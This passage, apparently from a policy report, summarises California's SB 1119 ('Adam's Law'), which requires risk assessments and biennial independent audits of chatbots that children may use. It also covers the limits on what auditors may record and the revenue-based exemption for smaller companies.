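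A second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", adds audits for chatbots that children may use. Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The law leaves SB 243's reporting rules in place. Operators must complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot (text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). For chatbots already available, the first independent audit is due by January 1, 2029, with another every two years and before any substantial modification that increases the risk to children.

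The auditor's report must describe how the operator tested its protections, which could include a check of suicide flags. But the operator may stop auditors from copying material or taking notes, which could make it hard for them to relabel a sample of conversations. The public will see only a high-level summary. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032.
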